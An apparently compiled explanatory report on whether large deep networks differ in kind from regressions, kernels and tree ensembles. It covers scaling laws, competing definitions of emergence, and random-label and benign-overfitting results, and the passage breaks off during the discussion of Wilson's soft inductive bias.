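# Are deep networks different in kind from earlier statistical models? Scale, emergence and measurement

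## Earlier statistical models, deep networks and the meanings of emergence

A deep network is a statistical model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, puts the results through a fixed nonlinear function and feeds them to the next layer. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the outputs match a body of data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are deep networks that predict text and have billions of parameters.

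Statisticians were fitting models to data long before computers existed, by much the same procedure now used to train deep networks. Researchers disagree about whether large deep networks nonetheless differ in kind from the regressions and word-count tables that came before them. They also disagree about how networks gain abilities as they grow, with some reporting that abilities appear suddenly at a certain size and others attributing the suddenness to how the tests are scored. The two disputes are separate, because a network could differ in kind from older models and still improve gradually, and even a very old model can improve suddenly.

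### Fitting a model to data

Suppose each training example pairs an input x with an outcome y. A model is a formula f(x) with parameters in it, and a loss ℓ is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, write the quantity that training reduces as an average over the n examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

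Minimizing the square loss, (f(x) − y)², over the training pairs is the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. A low loss on the training pairs is only a means to the aim of a low average loss on new pairs.

Five measurements are enough to see why the two can part ways. Let the true rule be y = x², and measure y at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correct values are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, but a slip of the instrument turns the last one into 5. Least squares gives these fits for a straight line, a parabola and a fourth-degree curve:

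| Model | Parameters | Average squared loss on the five points | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3.68 | 2.8 |
| Parabola | 3 | 0.02 | 10.8 |
| Fourth-degree curve | 5 | 0 | 14.0 |

The line cannot bend, whatever its slope and intercept. Bias is the statistical term for this kind of error. The fourth-degree curve has as many parameters as there are points, so it passes through all five, including the faulty one, and a one-unit error at x = 2 becomes a five-unit error at x = 3. An error in a different point would have produced a different curve. Variance is this sensitivity to the particular sample.

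Adding parameters usually lowers bias and raises variance. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes the textbook view that a model should be rich enough to express the structure in the data and simple enough to avoid fitting spurious patterns. On this view, the graph of test error against model size is U-shaped, and the analyst looks for the bottom. Bartlett and colleagues report that most classical texts give the rule of thumb that a model which fits noisy data too well will predict badly. Many deep networks, however, fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Test error can also fall a second time as the number of parameters grows, a pattern called double descent.

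### Three earlier models

An n-gram model predicts the next word of a text from the n − 1 words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the task with a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully". A reader might continue with "blue" or "clear" but hardly with "refrigerator". A bigram model (n = 2) uses only the word "beautifully" and bases its prediction on how often each word followed it in the training text. Training consists of counting word pairs, and Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, describe a bigram model as a probability table with an entry for every pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 words makes 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, most of which never occur in any text, so a model that uses more of the preceding words has a mostly empty table.

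A kernel method predicts the outcome for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The analyst chooses a function k(x, x′), called the kernel, which is large when two inputs are similar. The simplest version, the Nadaraya–Watson smoother, predicts a weighted average of the training outcomes, with more weight on examples similar to the new input. Other versions, such as the support vector machine, learn a coefficient αᵢ for each training example and predict from the sum Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). A standard kernel is equivalent to a dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) between two long, sometimes infinite, lists of features. The method can therefore fit strongly curved functions even though the sum is linear in the coefficients.

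Tree ensembles make predictions using yes-or-no tests. A single decision tree for loan applications might test whether income exceeds some threshold, then whether existing debt does, and so on until it reaches a prediction. To build the tree, an algorithm tries many variables and thresholds at each step and keeps the test that reduces the loss most. A single tree is unstable, since changing a few training examples can change a test near the top and everything below it. A random forest therefore averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones.

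### Fixed features and learned features

The parabola of the five-point example has the form

f(x) = w·φ(x), with φ(x) = (1, x, x²).

A person chose the features φ, and training found only the weights w. This is a fixed-feature model. Kernel methods with a preset kernel belong to the same family, and so in effect do n-gram models, whose feature is the identity of the preceding words. A deep network has the form

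f(x) = w·φ(x, v).

Here v stands for the weights of every layer except the last. Training adjusts v together with w, so the features themselves depend on the data. Tree ensembles fall between the two forms because the algorithm uses the data to choose the tests, but chooses them one at a time and does not revise earlier tests after choosing later ones.

In *A Brief Tour of Deep Learning from a Statistical Perspective*, Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran (2023) compare logistic regression with deep networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression, which weights the raw pixels directly, recognises about 92% of the test digits, against 10% for random guessing. Pictures of its weights show a blurry template for each digit. Typical deep networks reach 99.7%. Nalisnick, Smyth and Tran also trained a network whose first layer contained detectors for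 short local edges, which later layers can combine. They call this learning of internal descriptions arguably the most important reason for the success of neural networks. Before it became practical, researchers in image and speech recognition designed features by hand and then trained a classifier on them. The MNIST gap somewhat overstates the network's advantage, though, because raw pixels are about the poorest fixed features available.

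Letting v vary makes the loss harder to minimize. With fixed features and square loss, the loss surface over the weights is a single bowl, and algebra gives its minimum directly. When v varies too, the surface can have many separate valleys. Networks are therefore trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. Theory gave little reason to expect this to work on such surfaces, and Bartlett and colleagues count its success among the major surprises of deep learning.

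Most of the components of deep networks are old. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, had a single layer that compared a weighted sum with a threshold, and a rule that adjusted the weights after each mistake. By the late 1980s researchers were training networks of several layers to recognize handwritten digits, a problem that interested the US Postal Service. The turning point came in 2012, when a deep network did strikingly well in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. The newer developments are networks of many layers with millions and later billions of weights, attention, and pretraining a single network on general text before deciding how to use it.

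### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Pretraining reduces the average loss over a very large body of text. Kaplan and colleagues trained on 20.3 million web documents that nobody had labelled for any task.

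Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the first token's new description is the average of the values under those weights. In the Walden Pond sentence, a transformer can use "water" at the position after "beautifully", even though "water" is several words back and outside a bigram model's range.

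*Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023) traces attention to Bahdanau and colleagues, who in 2014 added it to networks that until then had to encode a whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the older components that read a sentence step by step and built the transformer on attention alone. The transformer translated better, and it trained faster because the hardware could process all positions at once. Attention resembles the kernel smoother, which also averages stored values by similarity, but a transformer computes similarity from lists of numbers shaped by training.

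Transformers also brought in-context learning to prominence. A user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, then adds a fourth English word, and the model translates it without any change to its weights. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this as generalising from a few examples to tasks the model was not directly trained on. Testing a model this way, known as few-shot prompting, became common with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020. Many of the disputed claims about sudden abilities rest on such tests.

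### Computation and scaling laws

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A transformer with N parameters needs about 2N of them to process a token, and working out the slopes for gradient descent takes roughly twice as many again. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly estimate 6N per training token, so that a run over D tokens costs

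C ≈ 6ND.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) puts the training compute of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. Dividing this by six times the number of parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two per parameter.

A scaling law is a smooth formula that relates the loss to N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with ample data, the loss fell in proportion to N raised to the power −0.076. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss at this rate would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, but they noted that the curve must flatten eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly.

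Later formulas include the floor. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs and used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

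L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms are the penalties for a finite model and a finite text. With 20 tokens per parameter, close to the best ratio that Besiroglu and colleagues derived, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOPs | Model penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
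|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.96 |

Each row after the first uses a hundred times as much computation as the row above and has a little under half its avoidable loss. The geometric mean probability of the correct token rises from 8% to 12% and then to 14%. The bottom row is an extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to runs with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

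The exponents are less certain than the smoothness of the curves. Kaplan's 0.076 and the 0.348 above describe similar networks, and part of the gap arises because Kaplan's fit leaves out the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues show that this omission can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended spending most of any extra computation on bigger models, whereas the Chinchilla work recommended increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. By the Chinchilla standard, GPT-3 was trained on far too little text. The Chinchilla recommendation still held when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis under three interpretations of the model sizes.

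Smooth laws of this kind also occur in models other than deep networks and on data other than natural language. For a bigram model that learns by counting, Barkeshli and colleagues derive an expected loss of E + B/D plus smaller terms, which is a power law with a floor. They also trained small transformers on random walks over a random graph, and the loss followed a power law even though the data contain none.

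A scaling law describes the average loss over all the tokens in a test text. Skill at three-digit addition matters for very few of those tokens, so a model could go from lacking the skill to mastering it without visibly changing the average. Claims about emergence are therefore compatible with smooth loss curves.

### Four questions inside one word

The term "emergence" came to machine learning from older debates in physics and biology, especially from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Wei and colleagues gave the definition that most papers on language models now use: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extrapolating from small models would not have predicted such an ability, and that performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. They also listed dozens of reported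 examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still includes "suddenly" in its definition, but reports that other researchers dispute whether the change is sudden.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, a critique of common claims about language models, found at least four uses of "emergent" in the literature. One of them has nothing to do with size: it covers any property for which nobody explicitly trained the model. Another is nearly its opposite and covers whatever the model learned from its pretraining text. Where the word does concern growth, it runs together four questions:

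- Is the ability absent in small models?
- Does it appear abruptly as models grow?
- Could anyone have forecast it from smaller models?
- Has the model's internal organisation changed?

Each meaning of emergence needs its own evidence. Showing that small models lack an ability requires testing them, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world with only large models, in which nobody would know how small ones perform. How abrupt a change looks depends on how many model sizes are compared. Model families often jump from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion and then past 150 billion, and Rogers and Luccioni expect that intermediate sizes would reveal a smooth transition. They also point out that models usually gain parameters and training text together, which makes the two kinds of growth hard to separate. A forecast depends on what the forecaster chose to measure.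 In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would reserve the word "emergence" for changes in internal organisation, which need not be abrupt and do not show on a performance graph.

The five measurements from earlier show that different meanings of emergence can give different answers. The first model was a constant, and the next four added x, x², x³ and x⁴ one at a time. Their average losses were 3.76, 3.68, 0.02, 0.003 and zero. The ability to follow the curve was absent in the first two models and appeared abruptly in the third. This jump could not have been forecast from the first two losses, which suggested a third near 3.6. It was easy to forecast from a plot of the straight line's errors against x, because the errors were positive at both ends and negative in the middle, which showed that x² was missing. There was no internal organisation to change,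 because a person supplied every feature and training only set the weights.

A network's organisation can also change without a jump in performance. For example, the first layer of a digit-reading network could change from blurry templates to edge detectors over a long series of slightly larger models, while accuracy rose by a tenth of a percentage point each time. Abrupt changes can also add up to a gradual one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a model that acquires many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those needed most often for the text. If the frequencies of the skills tail off slowly enough, the total loss declines smoothly even though the model acquires each skill abruptly.

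## Arguments over whether scale changes the kind of learning

Regression and deep networks share a training procedure, but they may still differ in kind. A large collection can need its own description even when every part obeys familiar rules. In the best-known statement of this idea, *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that knowing them is enough to work out how large numbers of atoms behave. Some very cold materials lose all electrical resistance, which is called superconductivity, and physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

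Anderson's main example is a series of molecules. In ammonia, the nitrogen atom slips through a triangle of hydrogen atoms and back some 30 billion times a second, so the undisturbed molecule has no charged end, although chemists draw it as a pyramid with a negative charge at the tip. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and turns inside out a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it turning inside out at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. The same quantum laws apply throughout, yet a fixed shape is the wrong description of ammonia and the right one for the sugar, and no single step in the series marks the change. Anderson also described sharp transitions, but in the mathematical limit of an infinite number of particles.

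His argument therefore concerns differences in kind, but does not settle whether they appear suddenly. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review covering fields from physics to sociology, also defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny although a single gold atom is not. McKenzie adds that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for novelty.

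In machine learning, the counterpart of the basic laws is gradient descent on an average loss. Anderson's examples show that one can coherently hold that this procedure stays the same while the concepts that suit a small model no longer suit a large one, but they do not show that this happens. Anderson himself thought there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones.

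Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, applied the idea that more is different to machine learning. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Uranium starts a chain reaction once enough of it is packed together, whereas a growing population gradually frees people from farming. One of his examples from computing is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could translate text when prompted with a few examples, though nobody had trained them to do so. In another, Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, when storing millions of sentences had become affordable. IBM's model was an earlier statistical model in this report's sense, so Steinhardt's own evidence implies that scale brought qualitative change to those models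 too. He concluded that people who extrapolate trends should expect to miss new behaviour. He also conceded that his list might suffer from selection bias, and it does omit cases where growth brought nothing new.

### Where statisticians drew the line

Statisticians had argued about a difference in kind two decades earlier, but drew the line elsewhere. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. Analysts in the data-modelling culture assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a linear regression with random noise, and draw conclusions about nature from the fitted coefficients. Analysts in the algorithmic culture treat that process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and urged them to leave it.

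Breiman placed neural networks on the algorithmic side, next to decision trees, and the results of the time gave little reason to separate them. On a set of handwritten ZIP code digits, a neural network that engineers had tailored to the data misclassified 5.1% of the test images. A random forest with standard settings misclassified 6.2%, and a support vector machine, a kernel method, 4.1%. Breiman was not a neutral judge, since he had developed random forests himself, but his method had the highest error rate of the three.

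In a comment printed with Breiman's essay, the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron wrote that the essay looked like an argument "in favor of black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He argued that if the bias-variance trade-off still held, the new methods must be accepting bias somewhere. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method.

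By the time of Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, he had come to think Breiman the more prescient of the two. Efron now described deep learning, random forests, boosting and support vector machines as heirs of regression that work at enormous scale. He nevertheless listed six differences between the heirs and the ancestor:

| Traditional regression | Pure prediction algorithms |
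|---|---|
| Assumes a smooth surface plus noise | Predict directly, sometimes in jagged steps |
| Seeks lasting scientific truth | Seek accuracy, which may be short-lived |
| Uses a formula with interpretable parameters | Work as black boxes |
| Researchers choose a few predictors | The algorithm creates many predictors |
| Needs many more cases than predictors | Can handle more predictors than cases |
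| Rests on a theory of optimal inference | Rely on held-out test data |

Efron groups deep networks with tree ensembles in every contrast he draws with traditional methods. He illustrated the differences with a prostate cancer study that had measured the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men. He trained each method on half the men and tested it on the other half. A random forest misclassified one of the 51 test subjects, boosting misclassified two, and a deep network with 780,736 parameters misclassified seven or eight. Efron then deleted all 348 genes that the forest had used, and a new forest built from the remaining genes made no errors. He inferred that these methods combine many weak signals, whereas traditional methods look for a few strong ones. Weak signals may not last, however, and a forest trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers made 12 errors when he tested it on the others.

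Efron thus saw a real difference between regression and the whole group of prediction algorithms. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution by Bradley Efron*, instead saw "more of a continuum" between old and new methods. However, Efron's network had no pretraining and only 51 training examples, which makes it a poor test of deep networks. His comparison cannot show whether a far larger network, trained on far more data, would still belong in the same group as random forests.

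### Fitting a model or teaching a student

The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that deep learning works by a radically different process from classical statistics, even though its equations and code are nearly those of regression. His 2022 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, takes up Anderson's phrase. Barak grants that a deep network looks like one more predictive model with more settings to adjust. By "statistics" he means the classical subject as textbooks explain it, and he notes that many statisticians now study deep learning and have moved beyond the textbook account.

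Barak begins by quoting Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat, who in 1992 judged the neural networks of their day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". They thought designers would have to build in the important properties by hand, because the bias-variance trade-off limits every flexible model, including neural networks. Barak calls them completely wrong, since transformers have even less built-in structure than the image networks of 1992. But their premise about the trade-off may still be right. By Barak's own account, a more flexible family of models needs more examples to identify the right member. Later networks had vastly more examples, so the forecast could have failed because the amount of data grew, even though the trade-off still held.

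Barak makes his positive case by comparing two pictures of learning. In one, an analyst fits a statistical model to noisy observations. In the other, a teacher gives a student exercises in a mathematical skill, such as computing derivatives.

| | Fitting a model | Teaching a student | Barak's evidence from deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | An estimate of one function | A skill that helps with other tasks | One pretrained network serves many tasks |
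| More and mixed data | Irrelevant features and mixed sources can hurt | More exercises, of more types, help | Larger and more diverse datasets give better representations |
| Returns to effort | Steadily diminishing | A concept can "click" | Some benchmark scores jump as models grow |
| Exact loss and data | Matter a great deal | Different textbooks can teach the same skill | Several training objectives work about equally well |
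| Difficulty | Most examples are about equally hard | Some exercises are hard for everyone | Different networks find the same images hard |

Most of this evidence comes from self-supervised learning, where a network trains on unlabelled data, for example by predicting a hidden word or filling in a missing part of an image. In the notation f(x) = w·φ(x, v), training first sets v using only the inputs. An analyst then freezes v and fits w to labelled examples. This last step fits an ordinary linear classifier on fixed features, so anything special about the procedure must lie in how the network learned φ.

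One objection is that deep learning became prominent through ImageNet, a dataset in which people had labelled every picture. Barak replies that this was partly a historical accident. He also cites an experiment in which he and two colleagues joined the early layers of a self-supervised network to the later layers of a network trained with labels. The combined network lost little accuracy, which suggests that the two kinds of training produce similar internal representations.

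Barak puts little weight on the observation that many networks have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Language models usually train on more tokens than they have parameters, and he thinks deep networks are special because they are "big in absolute terms". His case therefore holds even if Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, is right that older models show the same puzzling behavior when they have excess parameters.

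### How well the contrasts hold up

Of the contrasts with older methods, reusable representations are the strongest, because a fixed-feature model has no learned features to carry over to a new task. Even so, learning features from unlabelled data is older than deep learning. Principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901, finds the weighted sums of variables along which a dataset varies most. An analyst can use those sums in any later regression, but weighted sums are limited in what they can capture. Pretrained networks are distinctive in how many tasks their features serve.

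The contrast over more data covers extra examples, extra features and mixed sources. Extra examples of the same sort help a regression too. Extra features can hurt a regression, but by 2001 other methods could benefit from them. Breiman wrote that dimensionality could be a blessing, and described how support vector machines turn 30 variables into about 40,000 features by multiplying variables together. Mixed sources hurt when the same inputs follow two different rules and nothing indicates which applies, but text usually does indicate this. A bigram table built from English and French together predicts English about as well as one built from the English alone, because the words counted after "beautifully", for example, come almost entirely from English sentences. Counting French never makes the table better at English, though. A network that improved at one task by training on another, as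 a student can get better at calculus by practising algebra, would really differ from the table. Barak points to the mixture of sources on which Google trained its PaLM language model, but a list of sources does not show how much each one helps with the others.

Of the five, the claim that scale unlocks new abilities has the weakest support. Barak's main evidence is PaLM, and he notes that the graphs cover only three model sizes. According to the mirage argument, such jumps come from the scoring rule. The average loss improves with diminishing returns, much as it does in the fitting picture. In Barak's textbook case, halving the error takes four times as many examples. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited data takes six to seven times as much text, so the returns diminish faster.

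Weak dependence on the exact loss also appears in one of the simplest models. Efron considers 25 measurements scattered around an unknown value. Their mean minimizes the squared loss, and their median minimizes the absolute loss. The median's expected squared error is 57% larger than the mean's when estimating the unknown value, but only 2% larger when predicting the next measurement, because most of the prediction error comes from the scatter of the new measurement itself. Some of the tolerance that Barak observes may therefore come from judging models by their predictions. However, his warning about exact losses concerns models with many variables, for which this small example is weaker evidence.

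The inherent difficulty of examples does little to distinguish the two pictures. A badly written 4 that looks like a 9 is hard for both a logistic regression and a deep network, and Barak says that variation in difficulty would not be very surprising in a statistical setting.

He also cites the logbook that engineers at Meta kept while training a large language model. They changed the optimization method partway through and considered replacing the network's nonlinear function, much as a teacher tries another approach when a student is stuck. Such changes make little sense for a linear regression, whose loss surface has a single valley. But they would make sense for any model that is expensive to train and whose loss surface has many valleys, whether or not it was acquiring skills.

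Barak calls the student picture "hardly perfect" and does not regard it as a theory. He suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists. His contrasts that hold up best concern what a network builds internally and whether it can use that elsewhere.

### Emergence as internal organisation

Internal structure is also what Krakauer and colleagues look for. They come from the study of complex systems, where emergence means that a system admits a new and much shorter description that still predicts its behaviour. Engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following any molecule. The term typically applies, they write, when at least some of five conditions hold:

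- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general type produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the organisation changes rapidly or discontinuously as some controlling quantity changes, as when water freezes.
- Compression: the system forms condensed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds new building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
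- Generalization: abilities that come from one task help to solve different ones.

Only criticality involves a rapid change. They also distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, such as a crystal, simple parts with simple interactions produce complex structure that nobody put in. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, much of the structure comes from a complex environment. Knowledge-in systems, such as flocking birds, can still show emergence. But claiming emergence in a knowledge-in system requires more evidence, because a language model's training data, for example, may simply have programmed the ability into it.

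They do not accept an abrupt gain on a benchmark as emergence, both for this reason and because a score does not show a network's internal organisation. A program can fail every test until someone writes its last control loop, and then pass them all without anything having emerged. The comparison with freezing is also loose, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of interdependent parameters, an enormous body of text, or both. They also reject double descent as evidence, since linear regression can produce it.

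Krakauer and colleagues find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive. In an image network, the statistical pattern of the learned weights changed form at the model size where test error peaked before its second fall. Another candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its developers reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate over this case because a later analysis described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and because the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

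The five conditions require strong evidence, but they are loose enough for older methods to meet some of them. Principal component analysis compresses data and finds a new basis for it, so a regression on its components arguably meets two. A network could meet the same conditions without differing in kind from earlier models.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* He also rejects suddenness and size as definitions of emergence, but concludes that language models' abilities are emergent. A network that recognises cats has an ability that no single neuron has, and nobody can derive that ability from a description of what each neuron does. He borrows a criterion from the philosopher Mark Bedau, under which a property is weakly emergent if we can discover it only by running the system. Havlík connects this to networks' extreme sensitivity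 to small changes. In one study he cites, changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth affected the result as much as redrawing all the starting weights at random.

Havlík therefore sets aside several other explanations of sudden gains. In his view, a model has still acquired an ability even if a different scoring rule smooths the curve. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even under continuous scoring rules, but Havlík regards the loss as one factor among many. Lu and colleagues attributed the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, combined with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík replies that the examples in a prompt reach the neurons as numbers, just as the question does, so whatever the network does with them is an ability of the whole network.

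Havlík's criterion also covers much older models. No single tree in a random forest has the accuracy of the forest, and Breiman called it a Herculean task to trace how a hundred trees reach their vote. He also found that removing 2 or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and that 100 runs of a small neural network from different starting weights ended in 32 distinct solutions. If forests and small networks are emergent in Havlík's sense, the term does not distinguish large networks from them. Someone could accept all of Havlík's argument about wholes and parts and still believe that deep networks differ from forests only in degree.

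### Observations that would change minds

Barak's view would lose its main support if older models could match the reuse of learned features. Researchers could give a fixed-feature model the same text and computation as a pretrained network and compare the two on tasks that neither had trained for. They could also add French to a network's training text, keep the amount of English constant, and measure whether its English improves. A small gap in the first experiment and no gain in the second would favour the fitting picture.

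Evidence that forests and kernel methods level off as data accumulate, while networks keep improving, should weaken the case for a continuum. Efron's warning applies here, because the result would mean little unless researchers had tuned the older methods with equal care. A widening lead would also be only a difference of degree. It would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind if someone proved that no fixed set of features could close the gap without an impractical number of examples.

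Krakauer and colleagues would find the evidence for emergence decisive if larger networks had a compact internal model that smaller ones lacked, and if altering that model changed the network's answers in the predicted way. The case for emergence would weaken if researchers found only an ever-longer list of special-purpose rules.

Havlík thinks it is probably impossible to derive an ability from a network's weights without running the network, and he would have to reconsider his position if someone did. If researchers extracted a short algorithm from the weights and used it to predict the network's answers to new questions, Krakauer and colleagues could count that as evidence for emergence, while Havlík would lose his main reason for believing in it. The result would not affect Anderson's kind of emergence, since superconductivity remained a new property of matter after physicists explained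 it.

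## Deep-learning puzzles reproduced in older models

Several behaviours that researchers have called mysterious in deep networks, especially the ability to fit noise and still predict well, also appear in regressions and kernel methods. This is strong evidence that the behaviours do not require anything specific to deep networks, and so do not set them apart. It is much weaker evidence that deep networks and older models behave this way for the same reason.

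### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. Their networks, which had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, still learned to give almost every training image its assigned label. Training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a network reproduced 95% of the random labels.

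Networks trained on data with some labels randomised still fitted every label, and their test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels. The networks had learned whatever real pattern remained while memorising the wrong labels. Researchers later called this benign overfitting.

Statistical theory had explained good predictions by limits on what a model could fit. One measure of those limits, Rademacher complexity, uses coin flips as labels. Each of n inputs gets a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, and the analyst finds the model h in the class that agrees best with the flips. The measure is the average of that best agreement over many sets of flips:

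E [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the Rademacher complexity of a class of models is near zero, the models cannot fit noise, so a low training error must reflect a real pattern. For networks that can fit any labels, it is about 1, and the theory gives no useful guarantee of accuracy on new images. The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way, fails for the same reason. Both measures depend on everything the network could represent, so they are the same for a network trained on true labels that classifies 86% of test images correctly and for one trained on random labels that classifies 10% correctly.

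Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularisation, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, explains why networks don't overfit. With the standard devices switched off, their best CIFAR-10 network still classified 86% of test images correctly, down from 89%. Their ImageNet network classified 60% correctly, down from 78%, where guessing would give 0.1%. They concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

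The same paper also reproduced the puzzle in an older model. A kernel method with one coefficient per training example can match any set of labels exactly, by solving a system of linear equations. On the MNIST digits this exact fit misclassified only 1.2% of the test images, and adding a penalty for large coefficients did not help. The CIFAR-10 results, all without regularisation, were:

| Model | Accuracy on random training labels | Test accuracy with true labels |
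|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional network) | 100% | 86% |
| AlexNet (convolutional network) | 99.8% | 76% |
| Fully connected network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52% |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer | 99.3% | 51% |
| Gaussian kernel on raw pixels | 100% | 54% |
| Kernel method on 32,000 random image filters | 100% | 83% |

The 100% entries for the kernel methods follow from the algebra. On raw pixels, the kernel did slightly better than the fully connected networks and far worse than Inception. The last row uses 32,000 untrained filters that slide across the image as a convolutional network's filters do, and it closed most of the gap to Inception. Much of Inception's lead in this comparison therefore came from the sliding-filter design, and comparatively little from learning what the filters should detect. However, the networks were small, and their lead could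 widen with size.

### A flexible model with a preference

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wilson (2025) argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large models are not unique to deep networks and can be explained by older theory. To avoid overfitting, he recommends allowing complicated models but preferring simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. The textbook remedy is to forbid complicated models.

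His main example is a polynomial of order 150, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ. Training minimizes the misfit to the data plus the penalty

Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

so a coefficient costs more the higher its power of x. The polynomial follows smooth data smoothly, bends more when the data have more structure, and passes through every point when the data are pure noise.

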